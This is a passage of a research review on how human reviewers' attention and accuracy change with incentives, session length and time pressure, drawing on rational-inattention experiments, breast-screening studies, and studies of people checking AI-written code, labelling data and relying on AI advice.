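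One condition is that people make good use of what they have learned. Suppose most of the drafts a reviewer rejects are sound, and rejecting a sound draft does as much harm as approving a faulty one. She would do better to approve everything she now rejects, so her choices violate this condition, however much effort checking takes.

The other condition concerns how people divide attention between tasks. Suppose a reviewer is right about 90% of trivial messages, where a correct decision is worth 1, and about 60% of serious ones, where it is worth 10. For one message of each kind, her expected payoff is 0.9 + 6.0 = 6.9. If both kinds are equally hard to check, she could swap the attention she gives them and get 0.6 + 9.0 = 9.6 for the same total effort. No attention cost can therefore explain her choices, though one could if she were more accurate on the serious messages.

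Together, these conditions are a lenient test because they only require attention to shift in the right direction. The entropy model also predicts how far it should shift.

### Red and blue balls

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports four laboratory experiments in which people looked at red and blue balls on a screen. The payment for each answer depended on how many balls were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could have found the right answer every time by counting carefully. Most people didn't, which suggests that the effort of counting mattered to them.

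The first experiment tested whether people adjust their attention at all. In models with fixed attention, adding an option can't make people choose an existing option more often, but it can if people decide how much to find out. Suppose a physician can send a letter with or without a warning that applies to a few patients. Finding out which patients need the warning isn't worth the effort, so she never includes it. Then she becomes able to offer a treatment that helps most patients greatly but harms those few. Now she has to read the records, so she also starts sending the warning. Dean and Neligh set up a comparable choice with the balls and found that adding an option did make people choose an existing one more often. A reviewer's sensitivity (d′) may therefore depend partly on what the reviewer can do with the information.

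The second experiment varied the reward. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reproduce the pooled results for a version in which either 49 or 51 of 100 balls were red, with equal probability. A correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point gave a 1% chance of a cash prize. In this case, the entropy model's choice rule reduces to

P(correct) = e^(v/λ) / (1 + e^(v/λ))

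where v is the reward and λ the attention cost. The table compares the results with the formula, using the value of λ that fits either the lowest reward or the highest.

| Reward in points | Correct answers | Formula fitted to the lowest reward | Formula fitted to the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 51% |
| 40 | 71% | Over 99% | 61% |
| 70 | 72% | Over 99% | 69% |
| 95 | 75% | Over 99% | 75% |

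Accuracy rose with the reward, as the general theory requires, and 81% of participants in this experiment showed no significant violation of either condition. But a 19-fold increase in the reward raised accuracy by only 8 percentage points. To fit both ends of the table, λ would have to rise from about 7 to 86, but the model assumes it is constant. Pooling people with different attention costs flattens the response somewhat, but Dean and Neligh found that individuals also typically responded less than the formula predicts. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, an earlier working paper, reported the same weak response, though the two papers share some material and aren't fully independent.

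In the earlier example of a reviewer checking AI drafts, doubling the penalty for a missed fault raised the hit rate from 70% to 96%. If reviewers behave like the participants in this experiment, the real increase would be much smaller. Reviewers would also be less likely to stop checking abruptly when the AI's error rate fell below a threshold, since participants kept looking even for a 5% chance of a prize. The participants may have felt that they ought to do the task properly, and some reviewers probably feel the same.

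### Known odds and close calls

In their third experiment, Dean and Neligh varied the probability of each state and told people what it was. People took these odds into account sensibly, and few ignored the base rate. The entropy model also makes a more exact prediction about when people stop investigating. In the earlier example, the reviewer stops when the chance of a fault reaches either 11.9% or 88.1%, for any AI error rate between those limits. Only some of the results agreed with this kind of prediction. The exact hit rates in the earlier table of AI error rates are therefore doubtful, although reviewers may still tend to check less when faults are rarer.

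The fourth experiment used many possible numbers of red balls but only two actions, and different numbers often had the same payoffs. People were better at telling 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, which supports Walker-Jones's objection that the entropy model doesn't account for how hard things are to tell apart.

In the published version, Dean and Neligh conclude that the best fit comes from a more general model, which lets people respond more or less strongly to incentives and makes similar states harder to distinguish. This supports rational inattention only modestly, because a model with more free parameters can fit more kinds of behaviour. The entropy formula can still show whether checking should increase or decrease, but its numbers shouldn't be used to plan a reviewer's workload.

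### Is attention simply limited?

Fixed capacity that is already nearly all in use can't fully explain why people respond weakly to rewards. Caplin and colleagues tested this explanation. If capacity is fixed and using it takes no effort, people should always use the best information within their reach. In the experiment with 49 or 51 red balls, people were more accurate for 40 points than for 5. Using the same information when the reward was 5 would have raised their average earnings from 3.34 to 3.55 points, but they didn't use it.

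Caplin and colleagues applied the test to data from three existing studies. The data clearly contradicted fixed capacity when people judged the colours of balls, picked out the most common shape or counted balls. When people counted correct equations, the evidence against it wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because they were already right more than 80% of the time when the rewards were very small. When they judged the size of an angle, there was no strong evidence against fixed capacity at either prize level ($10 or $20). Extra effort may not help much with that task, since looking at an angle for longer doesn't reveal its size in degrees.

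Reviewing probably includes both kinds of task. Checking a letter against a patient's record is like counting, because a reviewer who tries harder will find more faults. Judging whether a sentence sounds right may be more like estimating an angle. If so, higher stakes should improve the first kind of checking more than the second. Neither this test nor Dean and Neligh's compares early trials with late ones, so neither can show whether attention fades over a session.

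### Do people know how hard it is to pay attention?

People can respond to incentives in the right direction and still misjudge how attentive they will be. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) tested this by studying demand for tools that make attention easier. If people judge their own attention correctly, one can predict how much more they should value such a tool when the reward for success goes up.

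Suppose a reminder raises someone's chance of finishing a task from 60% to 80%. If the reward for finishing rises from $5 to $10 and those chances stay about the same, the reminder should be worth about $1 more, which is 20% of the extra $5. We can predict this without measuring how much effort the task takes. If people choose their effort well, a small change in effort barely changes their net benefit, so the reminder's extra value depends only on how much it improves their chances.

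*Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, by Bronchetti and colleagues, reports three experiments on this question. In a field experiment with 1,373 users of an online education platform, they randomly varied the rewards for completing course modules and for using a planning tool. The second experiment had 2,306 participants. The researchers also measured how much people would pay to make a task easier, and whether practice and feedback changed that amount.

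In all three experiments, people wanted more help when the reward for success was higher, but demand rose too little. Bronchetti and colleagues suggest that people are uncertain or systematically wrong about how hard they find it to pay attention. Experience and feedback did not necessarily correct the mistake. Reviewers who can choose when to use a checking tool may therefore not distinguish enough between serious and trivial messages.

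## Does accuracy fall when professionals review case after case?

Breast-screening records can show how someone performs on the hundredth case in a row, which umpires' records can't because umpires get a rest after about seven calls. Specialists look at one woman's X-ray images (mammograms) after another, often for an hour or more. Fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, and many of the cancers that specialists miss are found within a few years because they cause symptoms.

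A reader who suspects cancer recalls the woman for further tests, which corresponds to rejecting an AI output. Recalling a woman with cancer is a hit, and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. Radiologists call the hit rate "sensitivity", but the hit rate isn't the same as d′.

### Two hundred women without a break

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed a year of records from 46 English screening centres, covering 1,069,566 women and 360 qualified readers. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women. Another 2,046 had cancer diagnosed from symptoms within three years, although some of those cancers will have grown after screening.

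The software recorded when readers entered each decision, but not what they did in between. The researchers counted 20 minutes without a decision as a break, because readers very rarely need that long for one case. They repeated the analysis with cutoffs of 10, 60, 180 and 480 minutes.

Readers recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.69% at the hundredth woman and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 61 and then 55, and most readers took more than two hours to reach 200 women. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the first recall rate and the last is 28,400 women. Neither the number of cancers detected nor the hit rate changed significantly.

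A modest decline is still possible. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five extra women, with a 95% interval from a 0.6% drop to a 0.08% rise. Over 200 women, that compounds to a drop of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% drop to a 3% rise.

The figures for the first 40 women are more precise, and they cover the 20 to 30 minutes in which most of the laboratory decline occurs. In an earlier analysis of the same readers, the estimated change in the odds was −1% (interval −7% to +5%). Detections fell by 12% to more than 25% in the three laboratory curves described above. Screening readers therefore don't seem to show so large a decline, although some had just finished another batch before the one analysed.

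Differences between the women are unlikely to explain the fall in recalls. In part of the data, two readers went through the same women in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women and worked faster as they went on. The pattern was also the same among only sessions of at least a given length, so it isn't caused by quick, confident readers working for longer. However, readers chose when to stop, so the records don't show how someone who took a break after 60 women would have done on the next 140.

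### A trial of opposite orders

In England, two readers examine every woman's mammograms, normally in the same order, so if their attention fades, it fades for the same women. In a randomised trial called CO-OPS, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested whether it would help if one reader started from the other end of the batch (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016).

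Suppose two readers check the same batch, and the share of cancers each one detects falls steadily from 90% at the start to 70% at the end. If they read in the same order, 1% of cancers get past both readers at the start and 9% at the end, for an average of 4.3%. If they read in opposite orders, the cases one reader sees late are the ones the other sees early, and the average falls to 3.7%.

The trial covered 1,194,147 women in batches with a median size of 35. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers went through each batch in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.02 to +0.04 percentage points. Rates of recall and of disagreement between the two readers were also nearly identical. In 30 of the 46 centres the second reader could easily see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the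 16 centres that concealed it.

The researchers hoped for one extra cancer detected per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the trial rules out a gain that large. But the trial is a weak test of whether individual readers get worse. Even if readers declined as steeply as in the example, the change it tested would raise the detection rate by only about 0.006 percentage points, which the trial was too small to detect. That estimate assumes that the readers' misses are independent and that every cancer either reader spots leads to a recall. The records of how each reader did at each position in the batch are much better evidence about fatigue.

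### A small decline in Norway

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, found a decline. They analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in Norway and counted a gap of 15 minutes as a break. In the raw figures, the hit rate fell from 93.2% for the first three women in a batch to 83.7% for those after the 66th.

Much of that fall probably comes from the order in which radiologists read the cases. When waiting times were long, colleagues apparently sometimes told radiologists about suspicious images, and the radiologists read those first. Backmann and colleagues therefore left out the first three positions and adjusted for time of day, day of the week and differences between radiologists. The table gives their adjusted rates, with d′ and the criterion c calculated from them.

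| Position in batch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

The radiologists missed more cancers as the batch went on, but their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue hardly changed. They became more reluctant to call an image suspicious. At the 150th woman in a batch, a radiologist flagged about 0.3 fewer cancers and 11 fewer healthy women per 1,000 readings than at the 10th. This is a loss only if one missed cancer does more harm than 35 or 40 false alarms. In Norway a second radiologist reads the same images, and colleagues discuss a false alarm before anything else happens, so neither mistake necessarily affects the woman.

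The hit rates in the table are too high in absolute terms because they leave out every cancer that both radiologists missed. The study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it.

The Norwegian and English results are closer than they first appear. In Norway, the number of cancers flagged per 1,000 readings fell by 10% between the 10th woman and the 200th. The central English estimate is a fall of about 8% over 200 women, and its interval easily includes the Norwegian figure. We should also expect a small loss of hits if English readers only changed their criterion for flagging a case. Their false-alarm rate fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases of the working day to 3.5% after the 90th. The same change of criterion would lower a hit rate of 80% to about 76%.

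Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that Norwegian readers may miss more cancers because they work faster. The median reading time in Norway fell from 35 seconds for the 10th woman to 23 seconds for the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the effect of a woman's position in the reading order on the odds of flagging a cancer, so most of the decline must have other causes.

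### Why do readers recall fewer women?

False alarms start to fall too early in a batch of examinations for tiredness to be a likely cause. In *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*, Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024) studied 15 American radiologists who read 121,652 tomosynthesis examinations, which show the breast in many thin slices. A gap of more than ten minutes between examinations marked the end of a batch. After adjustment for the patients' characteristics and the time of day, the false-alarm rate fell from 11.5% at the first examination in a batch to 9.4% after three. Reading time for women without cancer also fell, from 3.2 to 2.7 minutes.

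Abbey and colleagues favour perceptual adaptation as the explanation. After a few normal images, the visual system may adjust to the texture of healthy tissue, so anything unusual stands out more. An editorial by Iima and Satake, described in AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost*, adds that readers may also be changing their decision threshold, or criterion.

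The hit rate helps to distinguish between these explanations. If only the criterion had changed, the hit rate should have fallen from 82.6% to about 79% as false alarms fell from 11.5% to 9.4%. Instead it was 84.2%, not significantly different from the starting figure. That slightly favours adaptation, but the data contained only 1,081 cancers across all positions, too few to decide between the explanations.

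Breaks partly reverse the fall in recall rate. English readers who hadn't read any mammograms for at least eight hours recalled about 5% of women at first and 3.5% by the 200th. After any gap of at least 20 minutes, the figures were 4.7% and 3.2%. A temporary adjustment that wears off during a break, whether in what readers see or in how readily they recall, fits this pattern better than fatigue or learning how rare cancer is. Recovery from fatigue should bring back lost cancer detections. Readers also see at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so they already know cancer is rare and wouldn't forget it during a break.

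Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the change with a model of visual search that Jeremy Wolfe and others developed for rare targets. In the model, a reader examines the image area by area, compares each area with a criterion, and stops after searching long enough. If readers stop sooner and apply a stricter criterion as a session goes on, they will work faster and raise fewer false alarms without any change in d′. The model describes the change well, but it doesn't by itself explain why a break should reverse it.

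Experiments with other kinds of images show a similar pattern. Backmann and colleagues cite a review in which hits and false alarms both fell over runs of 100 chest X-rays, 60 bone X-rays and 100 chest scans, but not over 27 to 50 mammograms. These test sets contained far more abnormal cases than a clinic would see. According to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, the 30 easier cases in the bone study came before the 30 harder ones, so an analysis that didn't allow for difficulty would exaggerate any decline.

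### Later in the day

Other studies compare readings by time of day instead of time on task. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* (2020) uses the same Norwegian readings as the batch study, so the two analyses aren't independent. The predicted hit rate fell gradually through the day, and false alarms fell as well. The effect of batch position remained after adjustment for the hour, so time of day can't fully explain it.

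RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) describes a Rhode Island study in which Bernstein, Lourenco and Baird compared more than 40,000 tomosynthesis examinations with 57,000 ordinary mammograms. Among radiologists with five years' experience or less, the odds of recall with tomosynthesis rose by 11.5% with each hour of the day. At that rate, a radiologist who recalled 8% of women at 9 a.m. would recall nearly 12% at 1 p.m. More experienced radiologists showed no such rise with either kind of image. Lourenco suggests that their reading is more automatic and takes less effort.

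The less experienced radiologists may have been tired, but the study recorded the time of day, not how long they had been reading. The RSNA report also doesn't give the share of cancers they caught at each hour, so more recalls could mean that they were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, or that they became more cautious and caught a few more cancers. *Study Looks at Recall Rates for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis and Digital Mammography* (Hall, 2022) reports that the study included only 18 radiologists, so the less experienced group must have been small.

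By contrast, a controlled test found that accuracy did not vary with time of day. In *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection*, 69 experienced radiologists each read 50 mammograms at an assigned hour between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. Assigning the hour avoids differences between morning and afternoon patients. But 15 of the 50 cases were abnormal, and people in laboratory tasks tend to maintain their accuracy when targets are frequent.

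Readers can apparently get through two hours of screening with little loss of accuracy and still be less reliable after ten hours at work. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study in which Ruutiainen and colleagues followed ten trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Senior doctors found major discrepancies in 2% of the reports from the trainees' last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. In a study of 2.9 million examinations, Hanna and colleagues also found more major discrepancies late in shifts, on longer shifts and on busier ones.

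| Study | What "later" means | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, England | More women since a 20-minute gap, up to 200 | No significant change | Fall |
| Backmann and colleagues, Norway | More women since a 15-minute gap, up to 300 | Fall slightly | Fall |
| Abbey and colleagues, United States | The first few examinations since a 10-minute gap | No significant change | Fall |
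| *Time of day and mammographic reader performance*, Norway | Hour of the day | Fall gradually | Fall |
| RSNA, United States | Hour of the day | Not given | Recalls rise for less experienced readers of tomosynthesis |

The three studies that count cases since a break have consistent results for false alarms. Their results for hits differ, but only by amounts that a modest change in criterion and ordinary statistical error could produce. The rise in recalls appears only when results are compared by hour of the day, and only for one type of image and one group of readers.

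### Restaurant kitchens and parole hearings

Two studies outside medicine report larger effects. Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections in the United States. Inspectors cited fewer violations the more time they had already spent inspecting that day. They also cited fewer when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time, and more when the previous establishment they inspected had done badly.

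These effects may have separate causes. The first is consistent with fatigue. The second seems closer to the queue model, since an inspector who wants to get home has a reason to hurry even if she isn't tired. The third may occur because a bad kitchen makes inspectors more suspicious of the next one, much as a visible mistake can make a reviewer start checking an AI again.

The study counts citations, and nobody independently counted the violations in each kitchen, so fewer citations could mean more missed violations or fewer doubtful citations. Misses seem more likely, because inspectors usually have to find a violation before they can cite it, and finding it takes time. Inspectors also travel between sites, so a day's hours of inspection are not an unbroken session.

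The parole study is more famous and more disputed. Danziger and co-authors (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, who took two meal breaks a day. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65%. Many people took this to mean that tired or hungry judges default to refusing because it is the safe option.

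Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the cases didn't come in random order. The board tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of their cases, compared with about 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. The order of cases could therefore make the success rate fall from 35% to 15% even if the judges decided cases the same way throughout. It couldn't alone produce a fall from 65% to almost nothing. Danziger and co-authors answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

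Glöckner (2016) offered another explanation, which does not require fatigue. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. Suppose a judge has six minutes left before lunch and can guess from the file how a case will go. She has time for a probable refusal but not a probable release, so she leaves the release until after lunch. The last ruling of the session is then a refusal, and the first one after lunch is more likely to be favourable, even though she decides each case as she would at any other time. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could account for part of the pattern and that the original estimate was probably too large.

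The judges may still have tired. But parole rulings have no known right answers to compare them with, so the rate of favourable rulings doesn't measure accuracy, and neither does a reviewer's approval rate. The same planning could easily affect a log of AI reviews. A physician with five minutes before lunch may approve two simple drafts and leave a doubtful one until the afternoon. Her approval rate would rise before lunch and drop afterwards, as if she had become careless and then recovered. The English screening study avoided this problem because the software detected cases that readers had taken out of order, so the researchers could exclude them.

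### What protects trained readers?

Unlike most laboratory targets, a mammogram stays in view for as long as the reader wants, and readers set their own pace and breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled the timing of their images. There was little sign of a decline at low or moderate workloads, but one appeared at high workloads. People who check AI drafts usually have the same control in principle, but they have much less when the queue is long.

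Expertise may also make faster reading less harmful. Experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second whether an image contains something abnormal, and that first impression guides the rest of their search. A reader who cuts the search from 74 seconds to 55 may therefore lose only the least useful part of it. A physician reviewing an AI-written letter may get no such first impression, and one who saves time by not opening the patient's record skips most of the check.

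English readers also get far more feedback than most reviewers of AI outputs are likely to get. They have formal training, take an annual test on cases with known answers and compare their results with their peers'. Every month, each centre reviews the cancers found after a normal screening result, according to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. A reader whose criterion drifts too far therefore has a fair chance of finding out.

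Double reading does more to protect women from a reader's mistakes than to prevent those mistakes. If one reader misses a cancer, the other may still flag it, and colleagues settle the disagreement. But the person who approves a draft reply to a patient is usually the last to see it before it is sent. A decline in accuracy that does little harm in a screening programme could therefore do more in a clinic.

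The effect of a stricter criterion also depends on how readily readers flag cases at the start. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers recall women so readily at first that a stricter criterion mostly spares women with minimal signs of cancer from recall. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12, lowering the false-alarm rate from 30% to 20% reduces the hit rate from about 94% to 90%. Lowering it from 10% to 5.6%, as in the example of the 200 drafts, reduces the hit rate from 80% to 70%. A reviewer who already approves nearly everything has few false alarms to eliminate, so the same drift towards approval would let through many more faults.

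## Does accuracy fall when people check AI outputs or label data?

Almost no one seems to have published an experiment that compares how many planted faults people catch in AI outputs early and late in a session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes but does not test a way to check whether people overseeing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, still notice errors: planting known ones in the agents' work. In the closest experiment, from *Looks Fine to Me*, people caught more planted defects later in the session. But the researchers had shown them their results halfway through, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when reviewers get no feedback.

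### Planted defects in AI-written code

In that experiment, 36 people each worked through six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a defect that the automatic checks caught, and one with a "silent" defect that they missed. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance wouldn't have been zero, but rerunning the task's own example might not have exposed it.

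The table gives the share of tasks with a silent defect in which people reached each step.

| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

People checked equally often in both rounds, but their checks became better targeted. The order of the two sets of tasks varied between people. The improvement in fixing defects also remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Difficulty varied widely, with people fixing 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another.

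Feedback probably explains much of the improvement. One participant expected to pass all three tasks in the first round, but learned that one had failed, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Practice may also have helped. Tiredness could still have lowered detection by a smaller amount, but finding that out would require a comparison group without feedback.

The session was probably long enough for a decline to appear, since most of the decline in laboratory studies occurs within 45 minutes. The tasks with silent defects took nearly eight minutes on average, so if the others took about as long, the six tasks lasted around that long. But each person had only two silent defects to find, so the estimate of the improvement is imprecise. If we treat the tasks as independent, its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 46 percentage points.

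The study's measure of success counts only fixed defects, not false alarms, so the improvement could reflect greater sensitivity, a looser criterion or both.

People may also have quickly become less suspicious after seeing the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had produced a correct solution in between. A single success seems too little to tire anyone, so the drop looks more like renewed trust than fatigue. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and the overall detection rate was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

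### Choosing the human text in a pair

*Can Humans Detect AI?* found no change in judges' choices over a session. They read pairs of opinion pieces about remote work and had to say which one a human had written. The experimenter had warned one of the two writers that an AI detector would scan their piece. Judges picked the unwarned writer's piece 45.87% of the time in the first third of their pairs, 45.74% in the middle third and 46.03% in the last.

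This is a different task from finding faults. Both writers in each pair could use the same chatbot, and most writers pasted in its text almost word for word. So in most pairs neither piece was clearly the human one, and the question had no right answer. The percentages measure how far judges favoured the warned writers, not how many errors the judges would have caught.

The judges also had to pick exactly one piece from each pair, so this design couldn't detect the stricter criterion seen in the laboratory and in breast screening.

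The result is weak even as a test of attention. The 251 judges made 1,999 choices, about eight each, so a third of a session was only two or three pairs. If everyone had stopped reading by the last third and clicked at random, the rate would have risen from about 46% to 50%. With roughly 670 choices in each third, chance alone can easily produce a difference that size, so the study would probably have missed a complete loss of attention.

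Judges also finished only 76 of the 315 sessions they started. The analysis divided each judge's completed judgments into thirds, so someone who quit after three pairs still contributed a "late" judgment.

### Ten weeks of labelling tweets

Data labelling is closer to review in how repetitive it is. Labellers sort examples into categories so that developers can train or test an AI system on them. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

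Agreement between the students fell steeply. The study measures it with Randolph's kappa:

κ = (P − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

P is the share of pairs of labels that match, and 1/5 is the share that would match if people guessed among the five labels. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, which means that two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the seventh. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

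The students also repeated the same label on consecutive tweets more often as the work went on. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the trend was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues say this is consistent with labelling tweets without thinking carefully about each one.

Runs of this length don't require much carelessness, however. The final data set was about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets with that mix arrive in random order, a perfectly attentive labeller produces runs with an average length of

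1 / (1 − 0.15² − 0.42² − 0.43²) ≈ 1.6

The runs in the last batches are only slightly longer than this. The difference could be due to somewhat less varied tweets or to students no longer thinking about each one.

The timing of the labels may also explain the fall in agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. In the first two batches the students usually labelled a tweet within a day of one another, but in the seventh the average gap was over 20 days. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that deadlines and exams led the students to spread their work out. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but those who labelled a tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together and talking. If so, their early agreement was artificially high, and some of the later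 fall happened because they stopped talking.

The decline in agreement took ten weeks, and the last batch alone took a month, so it doesn't show what happens over an afternoon of labeling tweets. Students can also agree without being accurate, as when two careless students both choose "neutral". But Abdulmumin and colleagues have published the time of every label, so other researchers could divide the labels into sessions and look for a decline within them.

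### Crowd workers who speed up

Two older studies of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, reached different conclusions. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) asked people whether social-network profiles were real or fake. About half were fake, and each person saw them in random order. Crowd workers judged 10 or 12 profiles each, and their accuracy tended to fall as they went on. Computer science professors and graduate students judged 50 or 100 each and stayed as accurate as at the start. Both groups got faster.

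Tiredness seems unlikely to explain the workers' decline, which Wang and colleagues call "survey fatigue", because a set of ten profiles takes only three or four minutes at about 20 seconds each. The workers received 10 or 15 cents for the whole set, so they earned more per hour if they hurried, while the experts had no such reason to rush.

The workers erred mostly by accepting fake profiles as real. When Wang and colleagues pooled the Chinese workers' votes on each profile, 63% of the fakes were judged real and no real profile was judged fake. Accuracy therefore probably fell mainly because the workers missed more fakes. A larger penalty for mistakes might have helped these workers more than a rest.

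Accuracy hardly changed over much longer periods in Hata, Krishna and colleagues' *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), which covers about nine million tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such work. The task most like reviewing was checking whether questions and answers about an image were correct, in sets of 50 that took about three minutes. People who did at least 100 sets agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end. Their time per check fell from about 4.5 seconds to 3.4.

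These figures compare the beginning and end of a worker's whole time on the task, which could be months apart, with any number of breaks in between. Suppose a worker's accuracy falls from 92% to 84% during every sitting and recovers overnight. Average accuracy would be 88% in both the first week and the last, so the comparison would not show the worker's daily fatigue.

The study also leaves out everyone who did fewer than 100 sets. Hata and colleagues point out that the workers could stop or take a break whenever they felt tired, which many reviewers can't do.

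An experiment in the same paper shows how average accuracy can stay high because some workers quit. Hata and colleagues gave 1,134 workers sets of 58 image descriptions to verify. Each set included three whose correctness the researchers already knew. Some workers had to score at least 96% on these checks for their work to be accepted, while others needed only 70%. Average accuracy was about 94% in every group. But of the 267 workers who faced the 96% requirement and could see their score, 200 stopped after falling below it.

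The planted checks were also easy. One paired the phrase "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Steady scores on such checks, like steady scores on the most obvious targets in the laboratory, suggest that few workers stopped looking altogether. But they are weak evidence that the workers would have caught a subtler error, such as a wrong date in a fluent paragraph.

Effort can also decline with little change in accuracy. In another of the tasks, people described images. The share of descriptions that other workers judged correct fell only slightly, from 97.9% to 96.6%, but the wording became more repetitive. A few workers eventually wrote generic phrases that fitted almost any picture.

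### Quick answers and missed faults

Reviewers who decide quickly may miss faults because they spend too little time, but how long they choose to spend also depends on other things. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, judges picked the unwarned writer 51.6% of the time, close to guessing, in the fastest quarter of choices (under 10.6 seconds). In the slower groups, they picked the unwarned writer between 43% and 45% of the time.

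The survey made judges wait ten seconds before they could choose, so the fastest quarter apparently answered within about half a second of being allowed to. Each pair showed two 150-word extracts, which most people would need more than a minute to read. These judges probably answered quickly because they weren't trying to read the extracts, and a longer time limit wouldn't have changed that.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. Some of the extra time went to the repair itself. But people who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), which suggests that they read and thought more, and that keystrokes could be a misleading measure of diligence.

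People can also make worse decisions when they take longer. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer when more depended on their decisions, but they tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. They may have spent the extra time worrying about whether to overrule the AI instead of examining the evidence.

Speed also doesn't always predict accuracy when reviewers differ in skill. In Wang and colleagues' study, the Chinese experts took about 23 seconds per profile, less than the Chinese crowd workers, and were more accurate. In the United States, the experts were slower than the crowd workers and again more accurate. Abdulmumin and colleagues found no link between the students' speed and their agreement.

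Observed review times therefore don't show how much an extra minute would help. To find out, an experimenter has to set the time. Suppose 200 reviewers check the same drafts, with half randomly assigned 30 seconds per draft and the other half three minutes. Skill, motivation and difficulty will be about the same in both groups, so any difference in missed faults can be attributed to the time limit.

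### Experiments that limit the time

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports an experiment in which 28 participants assessed pathology images with and without time pressure, and with and without AI advice. The table gives their average error.

| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
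| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Time pressure increased error in unaided assessments, although the result was only just significant on a one-sided test. With AI advice, the increase was smaller and could easily be due to chance. The overall effect of time pressure across the four conditions wasn't significant.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which seems to extend the same research, looks more closely at the cases in which the AI was wrong. Bad advice misled people in about 7% of cases, and time pressure didn't make this more frequent. But under pressure, people gave the AI's advice more weight and made larger mistakes. The study used a countdown, whereas clinicians' time pressure usually comes from a long list of cases. Clinicians can sometimes spend less time on an easy case to leave more for a hard one, which a fixed countdown doesn't allow.

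The timing of advice may matter more when people are in a hurry. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) studied online participants during a 20-minute shift, some with a timer and some without. Within each group, some people saw the AI's advice before making their own decision, some saw it afterwards, and some had a mixture. People who saw the advice first were quicker and relied on it too much, with or without a timer. With a timer, the mixture also led to quicker decisions and more overreliance than advice that came afterwards, and it gave the lowest accuracy. The paper describes this evidence as limited.

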